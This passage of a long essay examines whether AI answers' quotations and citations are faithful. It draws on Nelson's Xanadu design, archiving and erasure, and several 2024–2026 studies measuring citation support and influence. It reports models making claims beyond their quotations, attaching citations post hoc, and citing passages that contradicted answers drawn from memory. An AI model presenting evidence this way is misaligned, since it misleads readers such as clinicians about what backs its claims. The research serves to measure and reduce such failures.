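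His larger complaint is that character ranges are defined without regard to meaning. He wants to point to a particular, meaningful part of a text, but that part may move to another page or change its wording, and before long no range may correspond to the one an author chose. Ranges work only for someone with access to the entire edit history of every source, and at that point, he writes, "you can just host your own copy!"

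Gwern is right about ranges on live pages, as the sentence about parking shows. His alternative suits a writer who controls both the commentary and the text and wants the link to follow the text as it improves. But an AI answer uses a quotation as evidence of what a source contained when the system read it. If the link follows the passage to its new wording, the evidence changes after the answer is written.

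The advice to host a copy is also much closer to Nelson's position than it sounds, because he accepted cached copies that carried the original's identifier. An ordinary copy has no such identifier, so programs may be unable to connect copies of the same article on two sites, and the reader has to trust that neither site altered it. Anyone can use a hash to check that two copies match, but it can't show that either matches what the publisher once posted. For that, the reader needs a record from a third party such as a web archive.

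Permission is the harder difference. Under Nelson's plan, people who published in Xanadu agreed in advance to let others quote and store their work. Most owners of web pages have not agreed to this. A company that saves every page its assistant cites is copying other people's work on a large scale, and displaying those copies publicly could take readers away from the originals. Showing only the quoted sentence with a little context would reduce that problem, but readers would have to trust the company about the rest of the page.

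### Publishers that block archives

Public archives could solve the problem of trust, but they don't have every page. The Internet Archive says pages can go unsaved for several reasons, including heavy use of scripts, login requirements, paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. Some news publishers now also block the archives' crawlers because they fear AI companies will take articles from the archives instead of paying for them.

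Such blocks almost certainly reduce the number of new copies, because the crawler can't save what it can't open. The size of the reduction is less clear, since the Internet Archive gives no figure for blocking alone and readers can still save some pages by hand. Zhang found that 25.7% of the cited sources refused a simple program that obeyed the sites' published rules for robots, which gives a rough idea of how common refusals are. A program that ran a full browser got a page from some of those sites, though not always the right one.

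Chatbots may still quote a publisher that blocks both AI companies and archives, but readers would then have no independent copy to check the quotations against. In the Tow Center's test, the free version of Perplexity correctly identified all ten passages from paywalled National Geographic articles, according to TechStory, although the magazine blocked Perplexity's crawlers. Perplexity may have found copies on other sites.

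Publishers and archives could agree, for example, that an archive would store an article at once but show only the cited passage until some time had passed. The publisher would keep its paying readers, and readers could still check a disputed quotation against the archived passage.

### When a source is corrected, retracted or erased

A frozen quotation preserves mistakes, and a self-updating one can contradict the answer around it, so it is probably best to keep the old words and report the new ones. When someone opens a saved answer, software could fetch the live page, search it for the quotation, and show whether the sentence is still there, the sentence has changed, or the page is gone. If the sentence has changed, the reader should see both wordings with their dates.

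The software would also have to flag the sentences in the answer that depend on the quotation, such as advice to visit in the last week of March. It can do this only if the system recorded those connections. A publisher's note explaining the edit would help more than comparing the texts, because only the publisher knows whether the staff corrected an error or postponed the opening.

Retractions call for a stronger warning because the words on the page may not change. A journal usually leaves a retracted article online under the same DOI and adds a notice, so a program that only compared the quoted sentence with the live page would find a perfect match. The program should also check the document's status and show any retraction notice beside the quotation, not only on the linked page.

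Legally required erasure is the one case in which the old words should sometimes disappear. European data protection law lets people demand that an organization delete personal data about them, with exceptions that include freedom of expression and archiving in the public interest. A court may also order a publisher to take down a defamatory statement. Nelson's plan, by contrast, deliberately made withdrawal difficult.

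A permanent address does not require permanent text. The store's operator can delete the text but keep the address and never reuse it. Anyone who follows a pointer to it then sees a notice that the text was removed, with the date and, where the law allows, the reason. Documents that quoted the passage would show a gap instead of a broken or misleading link. Shared identifiers would also help the operator find cached copies, although no design can force other people to delete them.

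The hash of a deleted sentence can still reveal it, because anyone who guesses the sentence can hash the guess and check for a match. For a short statement about a named person, such as a diagnosis or a conviction, there may be only a few plausible guesses. A system that erases such a passage should therefore delete its hash too and identify the gap by an arbitrary number.

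## When an exact quotation does not support the claim

An assistant could save the page it quotes, copy the words exactly and give them a permanent address, and its answer could still mislead the reader. A quotation supports a claim only if the quoted words are enough to establish it. A program that compares characters can check whether the words appear in the source, but it can't determine whether they support the claim because it doesn't analyze their meaning.

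### Two misleading quotations from one report

Suppose that a town council publishes a report with this passage:

Cycling accidents on Mill Street fell from 20 to 14 in the year after we lowered the speed limit. Sales rose by 5% in the shops of several traders who told us the lower limit had driven customers away.

An AI assistant writes that lower speed limits prevent cycling accidents, and quotes the sentence about accidents as evidence. The quotation is exact and the council's figures may well be right, but they don't fully support the claim. The claim covers streets in general, while the council counted accidents on one street. The council also reported only that accidents fell after the change, and a wet summer or a new cycle path nearby might explain the drop just as well. Better copying would not fix this, so the assistant would have to write a narrower claim or find more evidence.

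Another assistant writes that the lower limit has hurt local shops, and quotes "The lower limit has driven customers away." The claim goes no further than the quotation, so a reader who compares the two will find nothing wrong. But the council was repeating the traders' complaint in order to reject it, and the reader can learn this only from the sentence after the quotation.

Lawyers have long had to check both that a quotation appears in the cited source and that the source supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a paper on checking legal citations with language models, includes a prompt that separates these two checks. The model must first confirm that any quoted language appears on the cited pages. It must then read those pages and accept the citation only if they support the specific claim, not merely because the case is about the right legal topic.

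### How often quotations support what models write

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether quotations were exact and whether they supported the claims. The team is at Johns Hopkins University and has no connection with CopyGen. They built a question-answering system for clinicians from four American practice guidelines, on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes.

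GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines. In each set, one question requested a fact, one was about an invented patient, and one was about how to discuss the options with a patient. Another language model then chose the relevant sections for each question, about four on average. All fourteen models tested received the same sections, so differences in their scores come from how they wrote and quoted. They were instructed to answer in two or three short sentences and to attach a short verbatim passage to every claim.

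The researchers put each answer through four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into sentences, and a language model picks out those that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether each claim has a citation. A citation counts for the nearest claim before it.
3. A program searches the cited section for the quoted words, ignoring differences such as capital letters and spacing and allowing an ellipsis.
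4. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads the question, the claim and its verbatim quotations. It decides whether the quotations support every point of the claim, some points or none, or whether they contradict it.

The main result is the certified claim rate:

certified claim rate = (claims that their verbatim quotations fully support) / (all claims).

A claim with no citation, or with only misquoted evidence, counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached at least one verbatim quotation to 645 of them. The quotations fully supported 244 claims, so its rate of fully supported claims is 244/658, or 37.1%.

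The table gives the results for eight of the fourteen models. The last column adds claims for which a later search of the same sections found the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Certified claim rate | After searching for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
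| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

All 1,065 quotations that Claude Opus 5 wrote passed the verbatim check, but nearly two thirds of its claims went beyond the quoted text. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often at the earlier steps. Only 69.0% of its quotations matched the source, and a quarter of its claims had no citation. It also tended to repeat the guideline's words instead of making a claim, so the filter found only 345 claims in its 792 sentences.

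### What the quotations left out

The researchers sorted the claims without full support into four types. Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that had verbatim quotations but not full support, 347 were unsupported additions, which are details that the quotation doesn't mention. Another 40 were strength inflation, which turns a milder recommendation into a firmer one, such as "should" into "must". Nine were scope inflation, which extends advice for one group, such as patients with diabetes, to everyone, and five were causal upgrades, which present an association as a cause. None of the model's quotations contradicted the claim. The Mill Street claim, which combines scope inflation with a causal upgrade, is therefore an unusual failure for these models.

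In an answer about a pregnant patient and preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, Claude Opus 5 wrote that the patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the twelfth week, to reduce the risk. The quotation it cited supported the drug, the dose and the purpose but did not mention the twelfth week. A nurse could quickly confirm most of the sentence and might not notice that the quotation did not support the timing.

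Long sentences make more points, so they need more evidence. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3% of claims under 25 words and 28.1% of claims with 35 words or more. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 81.0% and 72.1%, and it wrote fewer long claims. If Claude Opus 5 had written short, medium and long claims in the same proportions as GPT-5.4, its overall figure would have risen from 37.8% to about 44.5%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%. Claim length therefore accounts for about a sixth of the gap between the two models.

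Claude Opus 5 attached about 285 characters of quotation to each of these claims, slightly more than the roughly 260 for GPT-5.4. Its problem was mostly that the passages it chose covered only part of what it had written.

The missing evidence was usually available. For each unsupported addition, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched all the sections the model being tested had received for a passage that stated the missing detail. It found one for 316 of the 345 claims it tried for Claude Opus 5, which raised the share with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. A program confirmed that each new passage was verbatim, but the researchers don't describe a second check that the passages supported the claims, so the higher figure is reliable only if DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the right evidence. If it did, most of these claims were faithful to the guidelines, and Claude Opus 5 had quoted too little to show it.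 Quoting too little is much less alarming than inventing details, but a clinician who sees only the quotation can't tell which happened.

The prompt was partly responsible, since it asked for a "SHORT" passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of claims with full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and the quotations became about a quarter longer on average. Developers could make the same change with little effort. But Claude Opus 5 still left nearly half of its claims without full support, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse than before.

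### How far to trust these figures

The 37.1% figure comes from the first of three runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in the other two, so differences of a few points between models mean little. But the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 stayed above 35 points in all three runs.

The figures also depend on an AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the researchers labeled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91% and 89% of the claims, and with each other on 91%. In all 14 cases where one of them disagreed with the AI, the human was more lenient, so the published rates may be slightly too low. With a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, the share of quoted claims with full support fell from 37.8% to 29.6% for Claude Opus 5 and from 76.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.4. The exact percentages therefore change with the judge, but the large differences between models remain. DeepSeek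 V4 Flash also selected the claims and was one of the fourteen models under test, though comparison with the other judges showed no sign that it had favored its own answers.

Synthetic questions make the task easier than real work because a model wrote each one from a particular subsection, so the guidelines always contained an answer. Clinicians also ask questions that the guidelines don't cover. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions. One approved them all, and the other approved 130 and suggested new wording for five. This shows that the questions were reasonable, but not that clinicians would ask them in the same proportions.

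Another limit is that the certified claim rate, which measures overreach, cannot detect a quotation taken out of context. The judge is given only the question, the claim and the quotations, because the researchers wanted to imitate a busy clinician checking an answer on the spot. It would therefore pass the claim about Mill Street's shops, which the quoted sentence fully supports when read alone.

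### Citations to whole pages

Most assistants cite a page without quoting from it. A whole page should be more likely than a single quotation to support a claim, since the evidence may be anywhere on it, but earlier studies of medical answers found that cited pages often didn't support the claims either.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup, a program that splits each answer into statements and has a language model judge whether the cited sources support them. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and had doctors check the results independently. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support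 about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers had at least one unsupported statement.

An average of 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and slightly more than half of its answers were fully supported. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, an answer with n statements would be fully supported with probability 0.7ⁿ, which is 49% for two statements and 17% for five. Medical answers usually make more than two statements, so the unsupported statements probably clustered in some answers. The 30% average therefore gives a reader little idea of how reliable any one answer is.

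In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) tested four models on 500 BioASQ questions, using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. They checked each pair of sentence and citation with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. When the models received three or five abstracts, the cited text supported the sentence in only 27% to 41% of pairs, and the share fell further when they received more. When the researchers gave the models the documents that experts had marked as correct, the answers improved but the citations did not improve substantially. Better search alone would not have solved the problem, because much of it arose when the models chose what to cite.

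The low range may partly reflect the method. If a sentence needs two abstracts to establish it, it can fail the test against each one separately even though it would pass against both together. *Verifiable by Construction* avoids this by letting its judge read all the quotations for a claim at once.

The pattern also appears outside medicine. In early 2026 the AI startup Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results. It found that about nine in ten were accurate, but about half contained facts that the cited pages didn't support. According to The Decoder, the links failed to fully support 37% of correct answers from Gemini 2 and 56% of those from the more accurate Gemini 3. Gemini 3 was 91% accurate, so only about 40% of its answers were both correct and fully backed by their links.

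TechSpot notes that Oumi relied on AI tools to judge the answers and that Google may generate different overviews for the same query. A Google spokesperson called the test flawed because it did not reflect how people search. These objections cast doubt on the exact percentages, but they don't explain why so many correct answers lacked support.

Chatbots can also retrieve the evidence and fail to cite it. Amani and colleagues took claims that the cited pages didn't support, all from real chats, and checked them against the other search results the chatbot had retrieved. A substantial number were supported by a page the chatbot never cited. For ChatGPT, these claims scored 3.33 on the researchers' factuality scale, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation and 3.35 for claims supported only by another cited page. Claims that no retrieved page supported were less factual.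 A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that a claim is false, and a careful reader may waste time searching the wrong page.

### Testing support before the answer appears

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for generating answers that tries to catch unsupported claims before the reader sees them. It is unrelated to the test by Ma and colleagues, despite the name. A language model first drafts an answer with citations, and an NLI model discards every sentence that the cited passages don't imply. The language model then answers the question again from each useful passage separately. The NLI model tests these sentences too, and software labels those that pass with the number of their passage. Finally, the language model merges the surviving sentences into one answer and keeps their labels.

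In tests with five open models and four sets of questions, this improved the citations without making the answers less accurate. But in the final step, the language model can rewrite sentences that have already passed the test. The prompt tells it not to change their meaning, but nothing checks the result. If it merged "accidents fell on Mill Street" and "the council lowered the speed limit" into "accidents fell because the council lowered the speed limit", it would add a causal claim found in neither sentence. It would be sensible to run the test again on the finished answer.

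Forcing a model to quote exactly does not reliably make its quotations more relevant. Yeginbergen and colleagues also scored how similar in meaning each quotation was to its claim. On the BioASQ questions, constrained decoding, which guarantees exact quotations, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 64.9 to 53.5 but raised Gemma-3-12B's from 69.4 to 76.1. Similarity is only a rough guide to support, since a claim and its denial use nearly the same words. Still, the results suggest that constrained decoding can make one model's quotations less relevant and another's more relevant, so developers need to measure the effect on their own model.

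### What access to the context can settle

Nelson's design gives readers the original text around a quotation, but it does not test whether the quotation supports the claim. In the Mill Street shop example, a reader who opens the council's report at the quoted passage finds the traders and the sales figures in the next sentence, so the reader can see the problem even if nobody anticipated it and no AI judge noticed it.

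The surrounding text helps less when a claim overreaches. The whole report might contain nothing more about accidents, and the reader would still have to decide how much one street proves. When a claim adds a detail that the quotation doesn't support, such as the timing of the aspirin, the evidence may be in a different section from the quotation. Nelson's content links could handle this because they let one claim point to several passages. Somebody still has to choose those passages, and Claude Opus 5 often chose too few.

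Defenders of Nelson's approach could reply that readers should judge support for themselves, and that a system only needs to show them the evidence. This reply has considerable merit. Two careful researchers disagreed about 6 claims in 70, and replacing one AI judge with another moved some scores by more than ten points. A bare verdict of "supported" hides such disagreements, but readers who have the source can form their own view and argue for it.

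The reply works best for readers who know the subject and have time. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that people seeking medical information may lack time, access to databases, fluency in the language or knowledge of the field. It also distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. A Facebook post could fully support a sentence about a drug and still be a bad reason to take it. The Decoder reports that Facebook was the second most common source in Oumi's sample. To judge whether a source is adequate, readers need to know about the study, its date and the people it covered, and the text around a quotation may not contain that information.

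An exact quotation may even make readers less careful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn that people often treat the mere presence of a citation as proof, and a quotation probably looks more convincing than a citation number. Readers may also not open the sources at all.

Automatic checks can also help readers who have access to the source. An AI judge could mark the words "from the twelfth week" as missing from the quotation, so that readers know what to look for in the source and can decide for themselves whether it supports the claim.

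Nelson's links would make such warnings reusable. A reviewer could attach a comment to the sentence about customers, noting that the council rejects it in the next line. That comment could then appear beside every answer that quoted the sentence from the stored text, as Barker's does for readers of Clark's essay. A mistaken or malicious comment would spread just as widely, so readers would need to know who wrote it. The tumbler would identify the account, but readers would have to find out for themselves whether its owner was competent or honest.

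## Whether the cited passage shaped the answer

A passage can fully support a claim that the model would have made without it. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved pages begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites that page. It may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have learned the answer in training and then picked a page that agreed. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way.

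*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and calls the second process post-rationalization. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document was in the model's input, supports the statement, and helped cause the model to write it. Checking that the document supports the statement doesn't test whether it helped cause the model to write it.

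A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in a source and writes something false. A search for support for the false statement finds nothing, but a test of influence can find the sentence the model misread.

Whether a cited passage influenced the answer matters most to a reader when sources disagree. In the invented question about Xanadu's source code, Nelson's article gives August 1999 and the encyclopedia gives 1998. A model that compared the two and chose the article has helped the reader judge which to trust. If it had settled on 1999 in advance and cited whichever page agreed, the citation would look the same but would be no evidence of which page is more reliable.

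### Citations attached after the fact

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because the pages did not shape the answer. The cited pages also have no influence when a system answers from one set of documents and then runs a separate search for citations. They may still help readers check the answer, and a label such as "pages that agree" would describe them accurately.

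A model that writes citations along with its answer has at least had the cited pages in its input. To find out whether those pages shaped the answer, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

### Removing a source

The simplest experiment removes one source and measures how much less likely the same answer becomes:

influence of source i = log p(answer | question, all sources) − log p(answer | question, all sources except i).

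Here p is the probability that the model gives to the answer, which software calculates by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A positive score means that the source made the answer more likely, and a score of zero means that removing it made no difference. Suppose the model gives the answer "August 1999" these probabilities, depending on its input:

| Sources in the input | Probability of "August 1999" |
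|---|---|
| Article and encyclopedia | 0.80 |
| Encyclopedia | 0.20 |
| Article | 0.95 |
| Article, blog post and encyclopedia | 0.82 |
| Blog post and encyclopedia | 0.80 |
| Article and blog post | 0.96 |

If the search returns only the article and the encyclopedia, the article's score is log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, using natural logarithms. The encyclopedia's score is log(0.80/0.95) = −0.17, because it gives a different date, which makes the answer a little less likely.

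Suppose the search also returns a blog post that repeats the article's date. The article's score falls to log(0.82/0.80) = 0.02, and the blog post scores the same, because either page can supply the date when the other is removed. Removing both gives log(0.82/0.20) = 1.41. Anyone who removed the pages only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Scores can also be near zero when the model knows the date from training. Removing every source would show whether the model could answer from memory, but not whether it did so when it had the sources.

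Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed an early solution that removes many sources at once. Their software treats each sentence of the input as a source, deletes about half of them at random, and records the probability of the original answer. After 32 such runs, it fits an equation that gives each sentence a weight, which is its influence score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

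Random deletion works fairly well when there is a single duplicate. Both the article and the blog post are missing in about a quarter of the runs, so the drop is detectable, and a simple linear fit to the logarithms above would give each page a weight of about 0.71. With five copies of the same fact, however, all five would be missing in only one run out of 32 on average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to have difficulty when many sources contain the same information. The method can also miss indirect influence. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source may barely affect the second.

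In Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, the software scores a whole citation, which can include several sentences. Let E be the cited sentences. The researchers add a necessity score, which is the drop in log-probability when E is removed, to a sufficiency score, which is the change when only E remains. The sum simplifies to

reward = log p(statement | E alone) − log p(statement | all sources except E).

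In the invented example, citing only the article gives a reward of log(0.95/0.80) = 0.17, but citing both the article and the blog post gives log(0.96/0.20) = 1.57. Duplicate sources therefore no longer mask each other's influence, provided that the model proposes citing both. Citing everything would also give a high reward, so the researchers limited the length of citations.

The researchers had a model propose ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, then trained the model on 2,000 examples of these choices. On a test with long documents, combining the two steps raised its F1 score for citations from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The experiment therefore shows that measuring influence helps a model find supporting sentences, but it doesn't show how often the new citations were faithful.

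### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested post-rationalization on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed to cite its sources. They added a short phrase that the model had cited in an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. A phrase on its own isn't evidence for a claim, so the model was probably matching words.

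These percentages lack a baseline. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) supplies one for a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in its input.

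Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, planting four words moved 9.1% to 14.8% of citations. On web text it moved 2.9%. The control, which had no planted words, mattered most for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model still cited 79% to 90% of these passages somewhere in its answer, but without planting it cited all of them, so the high rates are not evidence that planting attracted citations.

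Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on web text. This is unsurprising, because the training rewards did not depend on which passage a citation named.

The citations may also have moved because the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check a sample by hand. This explanation is weak in the Ledger case, where the planted text is an unfinished sentence and a better source was available. Either way, the test shows how easily a citation moves, but not whether the answer came from the article or from training.

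### Changing the facts

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They found a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the article on Xanadu were changed to say August 2021, for example, a model that answered 2021 would have followed the article, and one that still answered 1999 would have relied on memory.

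On 800 ASQA questions per model, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate depends on how far the new value is from the original. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. A model may be right to ignore a page with an absurd date, but it should not then cite that page for the correct date. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, although no passage still contained the correct value.

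The largest Qwen model did better in about a quarter of cases, giving both the value in the passage and the one it had learned in training, and flagging the source as apparently wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic checks could identify which answers came from memory. Natural language inference models did no better than chance. The researchers explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes a check for support. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but in this experiment the cited passages gave a different value from the answers. The inference models failed to detect this contradiction, probably because they were bad at comparing dates.

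Removal tests did little better. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. They averaged 0.79, but at most 45% of the answers they flagged came from memory.

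The main obstacle is that a model can have memorized a fact without using that memory to answer. In 220 cases, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages, but in 191 of them it followed the altered passages. In ordinary use, the model's memory and the page usually agree, and both may push it towards the same word. There may then be no single answer to which one produced it.

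### Looking inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token, from one run into the other. After each change, they measured how likely the model was to open a citation rather than end the sentence.

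Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the activations for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activations for the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. The researchers conclude that the process that determines whether a model cites a source can run alongside the one that produces the answer.

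A second experiment supports this. Making the relevant parts of the network 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and had little effect on the accuracy of the answers. But the documents were short and artificial, the model is small, and the main experiment tested only whether the model cited a source, not which of several sources it chose.

A model's use of stored knowledge isn't necessarily a bad sign. *FACTUM* (2026) reports that the parts of the network that recall such knowledge are more active when a citation supports its claim.

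### Text that comes from training

An answer can also contain text that the model learned in training and did not retrieve. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so software can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds exact matches between an answer and 4.6 trillion tokens of training text:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
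2. It keeps the rarest, by multiplying together how common each token is. Long runs and unusual words score lowest. It keeps about 23 runs for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the software sorted the positions in the training text in advance by the words that follow them, like entries in a dictionary. To look up part of an answer, it finds where that text would fall in the order. The longest match must be next to that place.

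The result resembles the display that Perlin wished for, but Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents should not be read as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem using the calculation 10!/(4!(10−4)!) = 210, which also appears in its training data. The model may have memorized that line, but anyone who did the calculation correctly would write much the same thing.

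A sentence stating a popular fact, such as one about the Space Needle, may appear on thousands of pages. The tool shows ten of them at random, and the model would probably have written the sentence without any one of them. To prove that a document mattered, researchers would have to retrain the model without it. Influence functions, which estimate the effect from the model's gradients, require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

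A highlighted passage may not be a real match. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping runs can create a passage that never occurs as a whole in the training data. Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks it into short matches that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models because it is secret. Silvello considers attribution to training data realistic only for open models with documented data.

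### Recorded quotations and unrecorded ideas

In Nelson's system, when Clark quotes Adam in an essay, he puts a pointer to Adam's words in the essay's content list, so the source of the quotation is known. If he deletes the pointer, the words disappear from the essay, even if other documents contain the same sentence and Clark knows it by heart.

The record contains Clark's words but not his reasons. He could have made up his mind years earlier and then looked for a quotation to support his view, a human form of post-rationalization. Likewise, a model that quotes by reference may have generated its claim without relying on the passage it quotes.

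Nelson's design can't link a text to a source that it uses without quoting. Suppose the assistant writes, "Seven years after Autodesk gave up on Xanadu, the project made its code public." One source dates Autodesk's decision to 1992, and another dates the release to 1999. Neither contains the phrase "seven years," so comparing addresses would not connect the sentence to them. A content list also can't show that a text depends partly on a source, since each entry either points to the source's own characters or doesn't.

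A content link could join the sentence to both passages, like the links that Wei and colleagues trained a model to write. But in their training data, GPT-4o picked the source sentences after the answers had been written, and experts checked that those sentences supported each claim. A model trained this way learns which sentences would justify an answer, so its links are no better evidence of influence than ordinary citations.

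Software could provide a more reliable record, because it can log exactly what the model received. If a system supplied only the two passages about Autodesk and the release and asked for one sentence, it could attach a link of the type "written with only these passages". In Qian and colleagues' method, the first draft from each passage could carry this type of link, but the link would no longer be accurate after the final rewriting step. Such a link would rule out influence from the other retrieved pages, but not from the model's training.

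A removal test, which measures how much the answer changes when the passage is taken out, could supply a second link that records the score and the name of the model. A human reviewer could add a third link of the type "supports". Nelson's links already have types, so a reader could tell the measurement from the reviewer's judgment.

Restricting the model's input can hide disagreements between sources. A model that received only the article on Xanadu, for example, could not detect that the encyclopedia gives a different year. A system would therefore need one step in which the model compares all the sources and another in which it writes from the few it has chosen, and the links would have to record both steps.

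## Showing the original beside the answer

A record of where a quotation came from helps readers only if software shows it to them. Nelson wanted to put the two documents side by side on the screen, with lines or bands of color joining matching passages. He calls this arrangement transpointing windows. Most AI products instead show a number or a website's name after a sentence, and readers must click to see the source.

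### Nelson's parallel windows

The idea goes back to a diagram Nelson published in 1965. Braided lines joined identical items in two columns, and dotted lines joined items that were only linked. In 1972 he published photographs of a cardboard and celluloid mock-up, with connections running between actual passages of text. The connections had to stay attached to the words however a reader moved or scrolled the windows. He believes John Walker of Autodesk had the first working version in 1988, but no pictures of it are available.

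In 1998 Nelson and Ian Heath made a demonstration for Windows 95, using material from *Caerdroia*, a magazine about mazes. When its windows moved, the connections followed the text, but users could not edit or save anything. Yee's 1999 viewer for Udanax Green could display and edit text, links and transclusions.

Nelson expected readers to follow a commentary next to the text it discussed, compare versions of a law, or find the exact words on which two writers disagreed. Writers would pull passages from old drafts into a new one, while lines showed where each passage came from and which passages they had not used yet. In *Xanadu Concepts Finale*, the transcript of a short video, Nelson says the whole point is "to be able to reuse and compare context".

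An AI interface could show the invented answer about Xanadu's source code in one window and the 1999 article in another. A colored band would join the 65 quoted characters to the same characters in the article, where the reader could see the rest of the sentence. A band of another color could join the paraphrase before the quotation to the words it condenses. The answer's last sentence would have no band because it has no source.

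### Gwern's pop-ups

Gwern complains that the Genesis demonstration was unreadable, partly because of clutter. The lines crossed one another, the commentary beside the text was too small to read, and at many scrolling positions he could read nothing at all. He would not want the display even on a large modern monitor. He also points out that Nelson laid out his own books by hand and could have put any passage next to any other, but Gwern found no examples of transclusion in the two he looked through. Film editors could also easily show two shots side by side, but they nearly always cut from one to the other.

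Gwern's alternative is to let readers zoom in on a source without leaving the page. On his website, moving the mouse over a link opens a pop-up with a title and summary, from which the reader can continue to a section or the whole document. The site stores local copies of many pages, so the previews can work after the originals disappear. He writes that with pop-ups "you are in effect using transclusion everywhere". He therefore objects to the layout more than to the principle of displaying a source by reference.

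AI answers avoid some of the problems he describes. An answer is usually short, and a reader checks one claim at a time, so the screen needs to show only one connection at a time. Readers have good reason to check, since assistants sometimes misquote their sources.

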